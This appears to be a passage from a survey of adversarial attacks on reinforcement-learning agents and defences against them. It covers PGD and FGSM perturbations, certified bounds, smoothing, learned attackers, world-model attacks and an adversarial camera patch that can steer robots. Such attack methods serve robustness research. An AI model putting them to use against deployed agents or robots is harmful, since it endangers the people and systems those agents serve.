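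Training a DQN on attacked frames can also spread the errors an attack causes through everything the network learns, because it learns from its own estimates for the next state. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training two networks. The first learns the Q-values in the normal way from unaltered frames. The second, the student, plays the game and learns to choose the same actions as the first, but from frames attacked with PGD. Training one network to copy another is called distillation. Carlini and Wagner had shown that distillation is no defence in itself, and here it serves only to make adversarial training possible.

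In a stricter version, the student trains on intervals instead of attacked frames. If each pixel may lie anywhere within a range, a computer can work out a range for every output of the network. For example, if $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2x_1 - 3x_2$ must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. If the preferred action's lowest possible score is higher than every other action's highest possible score, no perturbation within the limit can change the agent's choice.

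The table gives average scores over 15 games. The attack is PGD with four steps and a limit of about one grey level.

| Game | DQN | DQN, attacked | Student trained on PGD | Same student, attacked | Student trained on intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 3.3 | 112.7 | 121.3 | 154.0 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.1 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 | 90.5 |
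| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 | 5,167 |

Agents trained on PGD examples kept most of their score under attack. In ordinary play, their loss ranged from almost nothing in Boxing to half the score in Bank Heist, while in Road Runner they did better than the DQN. Interval training reduced the score only slightly in Freeway but by three quarters in Pong. It made the agent's choice of action provably safe against changes of up to 1.1 to 2.0 grey levels on average, depending on the game. Because these figures are averages over states, an attacker limited to one level may still find states where the guarantee fails.

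How strong should the attacks in training be? Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from a strong perturbation, but on the bridge the same perturbation makes the task impossible and the agent learns nothing from it. They therefore adjust the strength of the attack to each state, so that the agent can still achieve a return of at least

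$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

If the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.6$ means that the agent must still be able to earn at least 68 under the attack. A separate network learns to predict the return for each attack strength. A single gradient step sets the direction of the perturbation. This step is a variant of FGSM that follows the gradient of the agent's value estimate and keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components instead of using only their signs.

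They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength resisted mainly attacks of that strength, as Kurakin and colleagues had found with ImageNet classifiers. Varying the strength at random helped, but the adaptive method with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave higher returns with and without an attack. The evidence comes from one task, with three training runs per setting.

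A defence doesn't always make an agent perform worse when it isn't under attack. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on a grid of 8 × 8 cells. The robots used the same network, and each saw only the cells around it. Without a defence, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals, but only 2.5% did in the worst of 21 tests with attacks or noise.

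Training on attacked inputs with the penalty from Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the worst result to 59.2%, with ordinary success at 96.7%. Adding a term that rewarded stable choices under random noise raised the worst result to 77.5% and lowered ordinary success to 95.0%. Ahmed computed the training attacks on a frozen copy of the original network. In early trials, the attacks were computed on the network being trained, which soon stopped exploring and almost always chose the same action in a given situation.

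### Guaranteed bounds

The results above show how agents perform against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could always lower them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a set limit can push an agent's results below a stated bound. Li and colleagues describe several kinds. CARRL, from Björn Lütjens and colleagues, computes a range for each Q-value, as in interval training, and takes the action whose lowest possible value is highest. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 0.50 and a lowest possible value of 0.30, while "stay" has a Q-value of 0.45 and a lowest possible value of 0.40. CARRL chooses "stay", which gives up 0.05 of expected return when there is no attack.

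Later certificates cover the return of a whole game. Most of them rely on smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation before the agent sees it. The noise partly hides the attacker's change. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker's changes have a total ℓ1 size of at most $\varepsilon$, then the probability of any event can change by at most

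$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take returns between 0 and 1 and an agent that averages 0.9 with noise of $\sigma = 0.05$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the formula gives 0.38, so the average return can't fall below 0.52. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it gives 0.68, and the guarantee drops to 0.22.

The budget $\varepsilon$ covers the entire game, so these guarantees are much weaker than they may appear. Li and colleagues tested budgets of up to 1 on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent sees eight numbers, such as its position and speed. One FGSM step that moves each number by 0.05 uses 0.4 of the budget, so three such steps would exceed the largest budget tested.

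Their own contribution is to raise the guaranteed return by training agents to avoid risk. Instead of the average return $X$, the agent maximises

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[X]$$

with a negative $\beta$, which penalises returns that vary a lot. At $\beta = -0.5$, a policy with an average return of 10 and a variance of 4 scores about 9, less than one with an average of 9.5 and a variance of 0.5.

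On Lunar Lander, the guaranteed return rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell again at −0.8. A simpler task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine, suggests why. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in its reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change a decision that matters, but an agent that is too cautious pays for unnecessary repairs.

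Smoothing can lower performance even when there is no attack. When Ahmed added noise with $\sigma = 0.10$ to the robots' observations and took the most common choice, the success rate without an attack fell to about 65%, regardless of how he had trained the network. He therefore used the certificate to compare training methods and left the noise out of the agents he would deploy.

### Results that depend on how the attacker is tuned

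Learned attackers created a new problem in measuring robustness, because a badly trained attacker makes its victim look safer than it is. Like other learning agents, these attackers perform badly if their learning rate or other settings are wrong.

Andam and colleagues used advrl, their library of attacks and defences, to measure how much an attack's settings matter. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each of them with 432 versions of PA-AD that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% against each defence, about 22 versions, had little in common with the strongest against the others, so settings that work well against one defence often fail against another. Earlier studies typically tried between 30 and about 200 attackers, and many didn't report how they tuned them. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 per agent, which took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each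 task.

The next table shows average returns without an attack and under the strongest attacker found.

| Defence | HalfCheetah: normal | attacked | Hopper: normal | attacked | Walker2d: normal | attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (the penalty above) | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| Radial (bounds the loss under attack) | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
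| SA-ATLA (trains against SA-RL) | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA (trains against PA-AD) | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL (learns worst-case values) | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

WocaR-RL has the best normal return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but the worst return under attack on all three tasks. Andam and colleagues' Advis does best under attack but has the lowest normal return on Hopper. Advis uses recorded episodes to estimate what would have happened under attack. If an attacked agent would have been twice as likely as the recorded agent to choose the same actions, that episode counts double.

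The comparison isn't a fair test of the older methods as published. Andam and colleagues rewrote all of them and tested each one separately, although earlier work had often combined them with the SA-Reg penalty. The results also vary widely between runs. On Walker2d, the standard deviation for Advis under its strongest attacker was 1,463, more than half the return.

No single type of attacker found the lowest return in all 18 combinations of defence and task. Robust SARSA found it in ten, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one. Robust SARSA is an older method that learns a Q-function and uses it to choose the perturbation.

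### Agents with memory, and robots that follow instructions

The agents described so far choose each action from the current observation or the last few frames. A world model summarises everything the agent has seen in an internal state. It also predicts how this state will change, so the agent can learn from imagined games. A perturbed frame can alter the internal state and so affect decisions long after the attack has stopped.

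*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four agents from Dreamer, a well-known family of world models, in 20 simulated control tasks. It used FGSM and ten-step PGD with five losses. Two of the losses target the agent's actions, one its estimate of future reward, and two its internal state. Lowering the reward estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and making the actions more random did the most in 28. Changing the action probabilities directly, the closest equivalent of the 2017 attacks, did the most damage in only 12.

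They also varied the timing on four of the tasks. The table gives the average score for the four agents under one of the attacks on the internal state. The maximum score is 1, and each value is averaged over several perturbation limits, including zero.

| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| every frame | 0.55 |
| first half of the episode | 0.73 |
| second half | 0.80 |
| every second frame | 0.78 |
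| every fourth frame | 0.94 |
| every sixth frame | 0.95 |

Attacks in the first half did more harm than attacks in the second, although they covered the same number of frames. This may be partly because errors stay in the agent's memory, but an early mistake also leaves more time to lose reward. Attacking every fourth frame did less damage than adding random noise to every frame, which gave 0.89. Kos and Song similarly found a weak effect when they attacked every tenth frame. These attackers followed a fixed schedule and didn't wait for the moments that mattered, so the results don't show that rare attacks are harmless.

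Gradient-based attacks also work on robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language-action model takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) computed a small, colourful patch to place within the camera's view. Some versions disrupt the robot's movements, and another steers the robot along a path the attacker chooses. The attack reduced task success rates by up to 100% in simulation and also worked in a physical setting. Unlike a faint perturbation, the patch is easy to see, but because it is an object in the scene, the attacker doesn't need access to the robot's software while it runs.

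### Is FGSM still a good enough test?

Twelve years after its publication, FGSM remains a standard attack in tests of agents. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared it with PGD and JSMA on two tasks, Lunar Lander and a motorway driving simulation. It tested all 192 combinations of the two tasks, three training algorithms, four attack settings (including no attack) and eight defence settings (including no defence). The table shows results for undefended agents, averaged over limits from 0 to 0.05. A value of 1 means the same return as without an attack. SAC is a training algorithm for continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine.

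| Task and agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Driving, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Driving, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

Tested only with FGSM, the SAC agent on Lunar Lander would seem almost immune, but PGD reduced its return by 41%. Mohan and colleagues call JSMA the weakest attack on this task, which is true for the DQN, but JSMA harmed the SAC agent much more than FGSM did. The figures for the two agents aren't directly comparable, because the attacks on SAC had an ℓ2 limit and those on the DQN had an ℓ∞ limit.

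The DQN result on Lunar Lander is more surprising, since ten steps should work at least as well as one. The step size may explain it. Each PGD step was a tenth of the limit, so an input reached the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction, whereas FGSM reaches it in one step. The ARB4WM tests used the same step size.

This explanation doesn't cover Ahmed's robots. Only 2.5% of the undefended robots reached their goals under a single FGSM step with a limit of 0.20, compared with 72.5% under PGD with the same limit, five random starts and steps large enough to reach the limit. Ahmed doesn't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that both attacks raise the loss for the preferred action, while success depends on which action the robot takes instead. PGD may raise this loss further but cause less harmful mistakes.

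The defences in RoAd-RL were simple filters that process each observation before the agent receives it. Averaging the last three observations raised the SAC agent's result on Lunar Lander under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but cut the SAC driving agent's result under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.541. A detector that replaces suspicious observations lowered the Lunar Lander DQN's result under FGSM to −2.018, far worse than with no defence. The attacks didn't account for the filters, so even the improvements are uncertain. In the ARB4WM tests, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance, but much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for them.

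FGSM is still useful as a part of other methods. PA-AD uses it to turn a chosen action into a perturbation, and Schott and colleagues use a close relative to train agents. As with classifiers, a small drop in performance under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness, as the SAC agent shows. Testing with PGD as well exposes that agent's weakness, but both attacks account for only one decision at a time. Supporting a claim that an agent is robust therefore also requires testing it against learned attackers tuned separately against that agent.
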